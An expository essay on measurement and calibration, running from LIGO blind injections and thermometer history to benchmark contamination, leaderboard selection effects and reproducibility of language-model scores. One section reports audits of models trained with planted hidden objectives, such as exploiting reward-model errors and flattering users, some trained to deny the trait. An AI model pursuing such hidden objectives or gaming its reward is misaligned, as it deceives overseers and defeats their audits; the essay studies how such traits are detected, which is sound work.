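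In an earlier test, reported in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010), an automatic check for ground vibration rejected an injected signal of the same general type. The analysts judged that they would probably have pursued it anyway and would have ruled out the vibration as its cause, but they could not test that judgement once they knew the signal had been injected.

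Blind injection weakens Collins's objection but does not remove it. Moving the mirrors tests everything from the mirrors to the vote, but not whether a real wave would move them in that way. Physicists relied on general relativity for that assumption and used it to calculate the shape of the signal before anyone had seen one. The injection also imitated only one kind of source. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports a search that recovered the injection and covered pairs of compact objects with a combined mass of up to 25 Suns. In September 2015, the improved detectors recorded the first real signal, which came from two black holes with a combined mass of about 65 Suns. Other searches covered heavier pairs, but the 2010 injection had not tested those searches.

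### Calibrating a harness

For a benchmark score, evaluators can usually escape the regress as easily as the laser builder did. Suppose the second laboratory gets 55% on the 500 mathematics problems where the first got 70%. It can run its harness on 500 stored replies, 350 of which people have already marked correct, and check whether the harness also counts 350. The stored replies are the same kind of text that the model produces, so nobody can object that they are too unlike its real output. If the harness passes, the laboratories can look for the cause of the difference in their settings or in the model.

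More elaborate measurements are riskier. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, studied a method that arranges tokens in a ring and has a model repeatedly replace each one based on its neighbours. The method first passed a strict calibration on a simple mathematical system, where its output matched an independent prediction in every cell. Applied to language models, it then showed a sudden change in behaviour at a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) measurable to three decimal places.

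For four months Vera Zúñiga took such readings for facts about the models, but the change she saw came from the method. At low temperatures the line-break token filled nearly the whole ring. Changing the method while keeping the model fixed revealed the mistake, because adding one start-of-text marker to the input cut that token's share of the ring from 74% to 24%. Calibration had shown that the method measured the simple system correctly, but this did not guarantee that its readings meant the same thing for a language model.

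### Models with planted traits

The regress applies fully when auditors look for a trait that a model may be hiding. If they find nothing, either the model has no such trait or they did not look well enough. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, dealt with this by planting a trait themselves.

Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues taught a language model about a series of supposed errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The model also exploited errors that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggested that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, not just a set of separate habits.

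Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was or how the training had produced it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included using interpretability tools, questioning the model in unusual ways and searching the training data. The fourth team could use the model only through an API and did not find the objective. That fits the idea that access matters, but with only one such team, we cannot separate the effects of the missing weights, the missing data and the team's skill.

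*AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. The auditor was an AI agent, which made many more trials possible. Access to the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the replies. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it.

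### What twenty out of twenty would establish

Suppose an auditing team examines 20 models with planted traits and finds the trait in every one. If its true detection rate were *p*, the probability of 20 successes in a row would be *p*²⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.86. The perfect record therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is above about 86%, and a team at that limit would miss one trait in seven. To show a rate above 95% with the same confidence, the team would need 59 successes without a failure, and to show a rate above 99% it would need 299. Three successes out of three, the record of the teams with full access in the 2025 study, would establish only a rate above 37%, and even that overstates the evidence because all three teams examined the same model.

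The calculation also assumes that the 20 traits are a fair sample of the traits the team will meet later. Collins's objection applies to this assumption too, and it is harder to answer here than it was for LIGO, because physicists could calculate what a real wave should look like, but nobody has a theory that predicts what a hidden objective looks like when ordinary training produces it by accident.

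There are reasons to expect that auditors detect accidental traits at a different rate from planted ones, though the rate could be higher or lower. Researchers plant traits they have thought of and can describe in a sentence, since otherwise nobody could mark the auditors' answers. They often plant them in a short burst of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than months of ordinary training would. If the training documents describe the trait, an auditor can find it by searching them, whereas an accidental trait may not be described anywhere. On the other hand, researchers may train a model to deny its planted trait, and an accidental trait might be less well concealed.

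The difference matters for anyone relying on an audit. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a harmful hidden trait, and the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they detect 86% of such traits, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1.5%. If they detect only 40% of accidental traits, the same result lowers it to about 6%, which is four times the remaining risk.

Auditors raise false alarms, and a test in which every model has a planted trait cannot reveal them. A team that accused every model of flattery would score perfectly if flattery were the trait in all 20. The LIGO envelope could have been empty, and auditors likewise need some models with no planted trait. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, used this design on a small scale, giving ChatGPT one correct set of chemistry results and five altered ones. When asked only to evaluate the results, it caught three of the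 five errors. It caught the other two after the user mentioned that a teaching assistant had said something was wrong. It also raised speculative concerns about the correct set, although it kept the right answer. Six conversations are too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate how telling a searcher that there is something to find may help it catch errors and may also lead it to doubt sound work.

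Evaluators can partly test whether planted traits resemble accidental ones. They can plant the same trait by several methods and see whether the detection rate stays the same. In *AuditBench*, the rate varied with the method. When users discover an unintended trait in a released model, evaluators can also give that model to auditors who have not heard about the trait and count how many find it. Such cases are scarce and exclude undiscovered traits, but they resemble those traits more closely than anything a researcher can design.

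The third premise therefore holds for counting right answers, because people can check the harness against replies they have marked themselves. For hidden traits, it holds only relative to the cases used for calibration. It could be a matter of fact, in Boyle's sense, that the auditors found all 20 planted traits, flagged none of 20 clean models, and found nothing in the model under test. The conclusion that this model has no hidden objective would still be a conjecture about causes.

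## Measuring before there is a theory: comparable instruments and shared tests

To calibrate a thermometer, one needs something whose temperature is already known. Eighteenth-century instrument makers used melting ice and boiling water, but *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) recounts that the best thermometers of the time disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about where water boils. The Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to address the problem. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. Like the purged water in Huygens's tube, it then behaved strangely, reaching 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Experimenters got a steady reference point only by specifying the conditions, holding the thermometer in steam rather than in the water, at a standard pressure.

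### A thermometer to check the thermometer

Thermometer makers used ice and steam to fix 0 and 100, then divided the tube between them into equal parts. This is correct only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, shows that this assumption can fail badly. When a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer 26, although all three agree at 0 and 100.

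At most one of the three can be right. To find out which liquid expands evenly, one must measure its volume at a series of known temperatures, but knowing those temperatures requires a thermometer already shown to be right. This is the same circularity as in Collins's regress, and it affected everyone who wanted to measure heat, not just people with rival detectors.

De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, which he thought must give a temperature exactly halfway between them. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, the halfway point was 40. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he judged mercury the most accurate. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixture was really hotter than De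 Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that it was colder. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace argued for air instead, deriving its even expansion from assumptions about *caloric*, a fluid that many physicists then identified with heat. Anyone who rejected those assumptions could reject his argument for air, and physicists later abandoned caloric.

### Regnault asks for less

The French experimenter Victor Regnault, who published his main results in 1847, judged thermometers by their *comparability* instead of asking which one was correct. Comparability requires instruments of one type to agree with each other wherever they are used. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one is wrong. This test requires no theory of heat, only the assumption that a bath has one temperature at a time, which all sides accepted.

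Mercury failed. Regnault set his mercury thermometers to agree at 0 and 100°C, then heated them further alongside an air thermometer. A glass bulb also expands when heated, and each kind of glass does so in its own way. NYU gives his readings in degrees Celsius:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
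| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the top of the range, two instruments containing the same liquid differed by 6.5 degrees.

An air thermometer works by trapping air in a bulb and measuring how its pressure rises with heat. Regnault varied the density of the air between thermometers. At 0°C, the pressure was about 763 millimetres of mercury in one and about 583 in another. The two gave the same reading at 95.57°C, differed by 0.02 degrees at about 212°C, and differed most at about 340°C, by 0.29 degrees. Some gases would not have worked as well as air. A thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide read almost three degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320°C.

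Regnault's apparatus included a mercury thermometer, the kind of instrument he was discrediting, to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tubes that connected the bulb to the pressure gauge. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held little air and stayed at temperatures where mercury and air thermometers hardly differed. Regnault was also checking whether the final readings agreed, so he did not have to justify each step that led to them.

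Chang points out that such a test may not single out one type of thermometer. Mercury and air might both have passed while disagreeing, or every type might have failed, and Regnault would have had no grounds for choosing. His test was acceptable to everyone because it required so little, but whether it could settle the choice depended on how glass and air happen to behave.

### Instruments that agree and are wrong

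Comparability can expose only errors that differ from one instrument to the next, such as those caused by the glass. If air expands unevenly, all air thermometers will be wrong by the same amount and will still agree. The same limit applied to witnesses who shared a fault, however many there were.

Instruments can agree with one another and still be wrong. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, a device that infers temperature from the current across a junction of two metals, and got −40.5°C. According to NYU, six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. The modern value is about −38.8°C, so all seven instruments read more than a degree too low.

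Even Regnault's gas thermometers agreed only to within the precision he could reach. He found that air, hydrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers agreed to about 0.2 degrees, attributed the remaining differences to experimental error, and concluded that one of these gases would do as well as another. *High Temperatures*, an early twentieth-century textbook, reports that Chappuis found systematic differences when he repeated the comparison with much finer methods at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. Between the fixed points, nitrogen thermometers read up to about 0.01 degrees higher than hydrogen ones and 0.06 higher than carbon dioxide ones. The Bureau therefore had to name a particular gas, and chose hydrogen at a stated starting pressure and constant volume.

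Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. People use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. They began with their own sense of hot and cold. They noticed that fluids expanded when things felt hotter, and built devices that showed the expansion without putting numbers on it. They could then use those devices to correct their sense of hot and cold. A cave, for example, feels warmer in winter than in summer, but the device shows that it is colder. Numbered thermometers came next, and Regnault used the differences between their readings to find their defects.

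Chang illustrates the idea with a problem that Fahrenheit faced when he mixed fluids of different temperatures. The vessel warms or cools the mixture unless it starts at the mixture's temperature, which is what the experimenter is trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading and repeating the experiment. Suppose the fluids are 100 grams of water at 0°C and 300 grams at 80°C, which should settle at 60°C. Suppose also that the vessel takes as much heat to warm as 100 grams of water. A vessel starting at 40°C brings the mixture to 56°C. Starting at 56°C gives 59.2°C, and starting at 59.2°C gives 59.84°C. The first guess was 20 degrees too low, but each round removes four-fifths of the remaining error, so the experimenter can approach the correct temperature without knowing it at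 the start.

Iteration doesn't always converge like this, and with temperature nobody could check the result against a known answer. Chang concludes that we can judge progress by whether measurements become more precise, more consistent or wider in scope, but not by whether they get closer to the truth. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, objects that this understates how far the world itself determines the results. When methods that rest on different assumptions converge on the same number, the assumptions cannot explain the match. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin worked out the number of particles in a standard quantity of matter from the jiggling of grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiments, in which the jiggling was only a nuisance, led to a similar number by way of the electron's charge. Both men assumed that matter is made of particles,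 so their agreement could not establish that, but neither had assumed the number.

Isaac calls such convergence incontrovertible evidence of a stable feature of the world. Pouillet's results partly support this, because mercury does have a definite freezing point, but his different methods converged on a value that was slightly wrong. Air thermometers later passed a stricter check than comparability. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. As *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports, experiments by Thomson and James Joule then established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the new scale for practical purposes. The measurements that people had agreed on before this theory mostly remained valid.

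### Pierce's attack and the common task

Speech recognition laboratories in the 1960s had no way to compare their machines, because each tested its own machine on its own recordings and reported its own successes. John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Labs, attacked the field in a 1969 letter, *Whither Speech Recognition?* He compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that its researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that they built one impressive system after another and learned nothing certain from any of them. Pierce had also chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to cut its support for machine translation.

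The linguist Mark Liberman has explained in several talks how the US defence research agency DARPA got round Pierce's objections in the mid-1980s. Its programme manager Charles Wayne paid for research on condition that everyone worked on the same task with the same data, and that a neutral body, now called NIST, scored the results. The teams also had to explain their methods to each other when the scores came out. Some researchers hated it. One told Liberman it was like being back in first grade, with somebody setting exercises and then testing you over and over.

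In *50 Years of Data Science*, David Donoho (2017) considers the *common task framework*, a name he takes from Liberman, the crucial but unappreciated reason for the success of machine prediction. The framework has three parts: a public set of training examples with the right answers, competitors who use them to build prediction methods, and a referee who runs each method on test examples that no competitor has seen and reports a score by a fixed rule.

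For speech, the usual rule is the *word error rate*. The referee compares the machine's transcript with a correct one, counts the wrong, missing and extra words, and divides by the number of words in the correct one. A machine that gets one word wrong and leaves out another in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 20%. Nobody needs a theory of speech to count these errors, and a linguist and an engineer will get the same total.

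### Why a hidden test can settle a comparison

A program that stored every training example and its answer would get a perfect score on the training set and fail on anything new. The referee's *held-out* test, made of examples kept back from the competitors, reveals this failure without anyone having to look inside the program. If the test examples are a random sample of the cases people care about, the score also estimates how the method would do on the rest of them. The likely size of the error in that estimate, called the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a method that answers a fraction *p* of *n* test questions correctly. For a score of 70% on 500 questions, it is about two percentage points. The formula doesn't depend on how the method works, so it applies equally to hand-written grammar rules and to a network with a trillion weights.

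Comparing two methods is easier still, because only the problems on which they differ count. Suppose only method A is right on 60 of the 500 problems and only method B on 35. If the methods were equally good, each of these 95 problems would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen a little over 1% of the time. A judge who believes in B's underlying theory still has to accept that A did better on problems of this kind.

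The Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for better predictions of how customers would rate films, also guarded against competitors tuning their methods to the test. They could submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard, so Netflix secretly divided the test ratings in two, using one half for the leaderboard and the other to decide the winner. When the contest ended in 2009, the team narrowly ahead on the leaderboard tied with its rival on the hidden half, and lost because the rival had submitted 20 minutes earlier. Both final entries blended so many predictors that nobody could explain simply why they worked.

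Most benchmarks lacked this second hidden half, and researchers used the same test sets for years to decide which ideas to keep. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 surveys of evaluation problems in machine learning and reports that this reuse did surprisingly little damage. Textbooks warn that reusing a test leads people to select methods that suit its particular questions, but researchers had found little or no such overfitting on several well-known test sets after a decade of reuse, or in more than 100 contests on the platform Kaggle. Most of these tests asked a program to sort things into categories, and Liao and colleagues caution that tests of numerical prediction may suffer more.

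The best-known check used ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the main image-recognition contest of the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues (2019) built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking largely held. Later models kept their advantage over earlier ones, and on average each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had merely been tuning their models to the old photographs, most of that advantage should have disappeared.

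Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the drop in scores came mostly from the new photographs being harder than intended, rather than from overfitting. Recht's team had matched the new photographs to the old ones by how many paid workers agreed that a photograph showed the object on its label. Only a few workers judged each one, so some photographs got in through chance agreement. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. The ranking of models was therefore more reliable than any single score, though only for judging which model is better at this kind of test.

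### When the test gets into the training data

A held-out test works only if its material stays out of the model's training data. When test material does get in, the problem is called *contamination*, and it predates language models. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a popular dataset of small pictures, had duplicates in its training set. Removing the duplicates lowered the models' measured performance by up to 14% of its previous value.

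Developers train language models on text from much of the public internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions and their answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that benchmark material had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models it tested. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that the resulting inflation of benchmark scores grows with both the amount of leaked material and the size of the model.

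Suppose 100 of the 500 mathematics problems had leaked, and the model reproduced the right answer to every one. If it solved 250 of the other 400, it would score 350, or 70%, although it solved only 62.5% of the problems that had not leaked. A second laboratory that reproduced the test with the same problems would get the same score. Reproduction cannot detect contamination, because the leaked answers are in the model and both laboratories are testing the same model. Replication with new problems would detect it, provided they were equally hard.

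Scores can also rise because developers train on material that merely resembles the test. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It ranks models by these votes, adjusting for the strength of their opponents. Developers whose models appear there more often see more of the prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with public weights had together received less than a third. To measure the effect of such data, they trained otherwise similar models with different amounts of it. Raising its share of the training data from nothing to 70% increased the models' win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from the same kind of prompts. The resulting models may be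 better for users who write such prompts, but the gain is only weak evidence of improvement in other uses.

### The luck of the best of 27

Singh and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released its Llama 4 models. The practice resembles the Royal Society's rehearsed experiments, since visitors to the leaderboard see one successful run and do not learn how many others there were. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

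Choosing the best version is sensible, but the highest score is partly luck, so the published figure tends to overstate the chosen version's ability. In the extreme case, all 27 variants are equally good, each able to solve 70% of problems like the 500 in the test. With a standard error of about two points, any one variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring two standard errors or more above its true level. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the best of 27 such scores is about 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The company would therefore typically publish a score of about 74% for a model no better than the other 26, and a fresh test of that model would on average give 70%.

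Versions of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, so the errors in their scores are correlated. A lucky set of questions then raises all 27 scores together, and the company gains less by picking the highest. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the average advantage shrinks to about 2.0 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors. In the running case, the undeserved advantage would be three points at a correlation of 0.46 and only 1.3 points at 0.90. On Chatbot Arena, different people vote on each variant using different prompts, so the errors are probably closer to independent. If each rating there had a 95% margin of error of ±10 points, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add about ten points.

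In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured both of those correlations on the same five sibling models. The models took a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions and a mathematics test of 1,319. When Yang and Chen pooled all the questions, the correlation was 0.90. But the leaderboard they were studying averages test scores, so a small test counts as much as a large one and contributes far more of the random error. On an average of the two scores, the correlation was 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when they treated the subjects in the general-knowledge test, and not only the individual questions, as a random sample. Someone who has never seen a company's private variants cannot know which correlation applies to them.

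Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many variants a company could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing, for each possible level of correlation between the variants. This avoids guessing how many it did try. In their examples, 27 correlated variants call for the same caution as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

### What test makers have done

Some test makers keep replacing the questions to counter contamination. *LiveBench* (White and colleagues, 2024) draws on recent sources such as new mathematics competitions and news articles, and *LiveCodeBench* (Jain and colleagues, 2024) records the date of each programming problem, so that evaluators can count only those published after a model's training data ends. This restores the held-out test but makes scores harder to compare over time. Scores from this spring and last spring come from different questions, so the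 only fair way to compare the models is to run the older one on the new questions, if its developer still offers it.

Other test makers keep their questions secret. This is simple for a model with public weights, which an evaluator can download and test in private. The developer of a closed model receives every question sent through its API, so the evaluator has to trust a promise not to store the questions or train on them. Trask and colleagues report a pilot in which a Google model answered secret questions inside a secure enclave, encrypted hardware that kept the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key for mistakes.

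Progress on selective reporting has been slower. Singh and colleagues asked Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including for private variants, and to set a public limit on how many variants a company may test at once, for example three. The organisers disputed parts of the analysis and replied that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. They had already tightened their rules after Meta's Llama 4 entry was found to be a version customised to please voters, not the one Meta had released. But in September 2026 Yang and Chen wrote that the number of private variants behind a leaderboard score, and how similar those variants are, were still not public.

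Publishing the number of variants tried would help readers discount for luck, and retesting the chosen variant on new questions would make most of that discounting unnecessary. Neither step would make a lead convincing if it was too small to distinguish from chance. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and asked whether the higher-ranked model was demonstrably better. In 391 pairs, the gap was within the range of chance, even assuming that nobody had tried more than one variant.

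## Whether scores for AI systems can be reproduced

Most published benchmark scores come without the settings that a second laboratory would need to repeat the test. This is a practical problem for the third premise, which looked safe in principle because anyone can check a harness against replies that people have marked.

### What published scores leave out

*Evaluation Cards* collects scores from leaderboards, papers and the logs of common harnesses, and matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Its 2026 collection held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The project's software checked whether a minimal set of settings was recorded for each combination of model, benchmark and scoring measure. Ordinary tests needed only two settings: the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls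 randomness. Tests of *agents*, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, also needed details such as the evaluation plan and the limits on a run.

Of the 50,461 entries, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of these settings, and every entry for agents lacked both the plan and the limits. Where developers and outsiders had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them. The checklist was lenient, since it did not cover hardware or random seeds. However, the software may have missed settings that evaluators gave in an appendix, so the share of evaluations that left out a setting may be lower than 96.5%.

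Scores for AI systems are rarely checked by a second party. *Evaluation Cards* found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases (51.9%) where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. The paper also gives a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all pairs with more than one reporting party, but many of those pairs probably have no two scores on the same measure to compare. Neither figure is a reliable error rate for AI scores in general, because people may be more likely to publish a second score when they doubt the first.

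*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared repository that supplies much of this data. The repository covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and its builders had to convert results from 31 formats. Each record has fields for who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, what the score means and, optionally, every question and reply. The company whose service ran the model was missing from 98% of rows. A few very large sources account for much of that figure, but even when each format is weighted equally, only 27% of rows included the service and only 23% included the temperature.

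Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 developers' technical reports on open-weight models. The developers had rerun the rival models under one set-up in eight reports, and had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere in 22. A copied score may be accurate, but if it came from a different harness, a reader cannot tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier procedure. Only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party, and only one disclosed all three of the mixture of training data, its amount and the computing power used. Rebuilding the model would require all three, but repeating a test on the published weights would not.

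Two language models coded the reports for Türkoğlu's study, and a third settled the cases where their codes differed. A script confirmed that the passages they quoted appear in the reports, but no person has checked whether the models coded the reports correctly, so the counts are approximate. The sample also excludes models whose documentation doesn't link to a paper, and these are probably the worst documented.

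### Why two laboratories get different scores

The harness alone can change a score a great deal. Batzner and colleagues note that LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model from Meta, scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice test MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another. Harnesses can differ even in how they determine which of four answers a model has chosen. One may compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D, while another compares the probabilities of the full text of each answer. These methods can select different answers, because the most probable letter may not correspond to the most probable text.

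Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project, and compared the results question by question. On one benchmark, the rerun used entirely different examples because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows from which the harness picked them. On another, one model's official replies were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. Average scores alone would have shown that something was wrong, but the researchers needed the individual replies to identify the problem.

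Laboratories sometimes use the same name for different measures. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Some programs calculate it per token and others per word, and a word often contains several tokens. The same predictions give Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word.

Scores also depend on prompts and sampling settings. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 5,760 questions about compass directions. It scored 55% with the default settings, and 59% with the temperature at zero and a fixed *seed*, the number that starts a random-number generator. Evaluators cannot simply correct for such effects, because they vary between systems. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) made the same configuration change in three systems that sorted users'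 requests. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points in one, fell by 3.4 in another and did not change in the third.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most probable token, but the output can still vary between runs because computers round the results of their arithmetic. The order in which they add numbers can therefore affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. Adding 4 and 4 and then 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Adding 1,000 and 4 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 again leaves 1,000. A commercial service handles many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards may then be different.

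Blackwell and colleagues found no combination of settings that made all six of their models give the same answers every time. With a fixed seed, only one model always did so, a small one running on a single Mac, where no other users' requests could interfere. Models used to grade answers also vary. In one of the applications that Grynets and colleagues tested, a judge model at temperature zero changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items when it graded them again.

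An agent's score depends heavily on how much effort and which tools the evaluator allows. Batzner and colleagues compared two programs that connect a model to its tools. Switching from one to the other substantially raised the accuracy of one Claude model and lowered that of another. The number of attempts also matters. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave a model ten attempts at each of 79 hacking exercises, and it solved 45 of them in some attempts but not others. A laboratory that counts an exercise as solved after a single success will report a much higher score than one that averages the ten attempts.

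Finally, the model may change while its name stays the same. Blackwell and colleagues listed five dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and some services could replace one version with the next automatically. Even a fixed version may behave differently from one supplier to another. The model averaged 83.3% through Microsoft's service and 84.0% through OpenAI's over 90 runs of the same 100 questions. That difference is less than one question in a hundred, but chance would produce one that large only about 1% of the time. A supplier can cause larger differences by compressing the weights to save money or by misconfiguring the software. When a developer withdraws a closed-weight model, outsiders can no longer rerun the test.

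### How much chance can explain

To judge whether two scores conflict, the laboratories need to know how much the scores could differ by chance. A score of 70% on 500 randomly drawn questions has a standard error of about two percentage points. When used to estimate performance on similar questions, the score therefore has a 95% margin of error of about four points (1.96 standard errors).

A laboratory that reuses the same 500 questions does not have to allow for the luck of the draw. Its score can differ by chance only because the model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. If the model solves question *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and its successes on different questions are independent, the number it solves varies from run to run with a standard deviation of

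√(Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*))

Suppose a model always solves 300 of a benchmark's 500 questions, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 100 half the time. It then averages 350 correct answers, or 70%, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25) = 5 questions, or one percentage point. Two runs would differ by less than about 2.8 points 95% of the time. Counts of 350 and 346 differ by only 0.8 points, which is well within that range.

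A 15-point gap between scores of 70% and 55% is too large to attribute to chance. Run-to-run variation is greatest when the model is equally unsure of every question. Even then, if the model's expected score were 62.5%, midway between the two, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. The gap is almost five times that, and chance would produce one as large about once in a million pairs of runs. So the procedures must have differed, or the laboratories must have tested different models. A temporary fault could spoil many answers at once and break the assumption that they are independent, but it would also be a fault in the procedure.

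Repeating a test only slightly improves predictions about new questions. In the example above, averaging ten runs reduces the run-to-run standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.3 points, but the margin for new questions only from 4.0 to 3.6 points. Most of that margin comes from the choice of questions, so narrowing it much further requires a test with more questions.

For reproduction, repeated runs are very useful. Blackwell and colleagues recommend using them to calculate a *prediction interval*, the range in which a repeat of the test should fall. If *n* runs have an average of *x̄* and a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n*′ further runs should, 95% of the time, lie within

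*x̄* ± *t* · *s* · √(1/*n* + 1/*n*′)

The multiplier *t* comes from a standard statistical table and is larger when *n* is small, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the first laboratory made ten runs that averaged 70% with a standard deviation of one point, *t* is 2.26, and a single run elsewhere should fall between 67.6% and 72.4%. With three runs and the same average and standard deviation, the range would be 65% to 75%. If the first laboratory publishes the interval, others can check whether their score is close enough to count as the same result.

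*Evaluation Cards* used a fixed 5% threshold for disagreement, without allowing for chance. On 500 questions with an average score of 70%, two runs would differ by that much less than a tenth of the time, even if the model had the same 70% chance of answering each question correctly. On 100 questions, the same model's scores would differ by more than five points about 40% of the time. Some of the disagreements behind the 51.9% may therefore be due to chance on short tests, but chance cannot explain a gap like the one for LLaMA 65B, on a test of some 14,000 questions.

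### Governments run the same tests

Government institutes have measured some of these effects by running tests together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) links institutes in nine countries and the European Union. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises that the network has published, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and reports finding no later ones.

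In the July 2025 exercise, British, Australian and EU evaluators tested two models on two sets of hacking exercises. They agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running commands and Python programs. Then they changed one setting at a time and kept the others fixed.

Seah and colleagues found that several settings mattered less than they had expected. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the tools had a significant effect on the success rate. The models worked around the missing tool, for example by running Python from the command line, but used far more tokens. Doubling the token limit hardly helped either. Temperature mattered for only one of the two models, whose average score on the easier set fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Because the exercise covered only two models,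 it cannot establish which settings are generally safe to ignore, and the temperature results suggest that this depends on the model.

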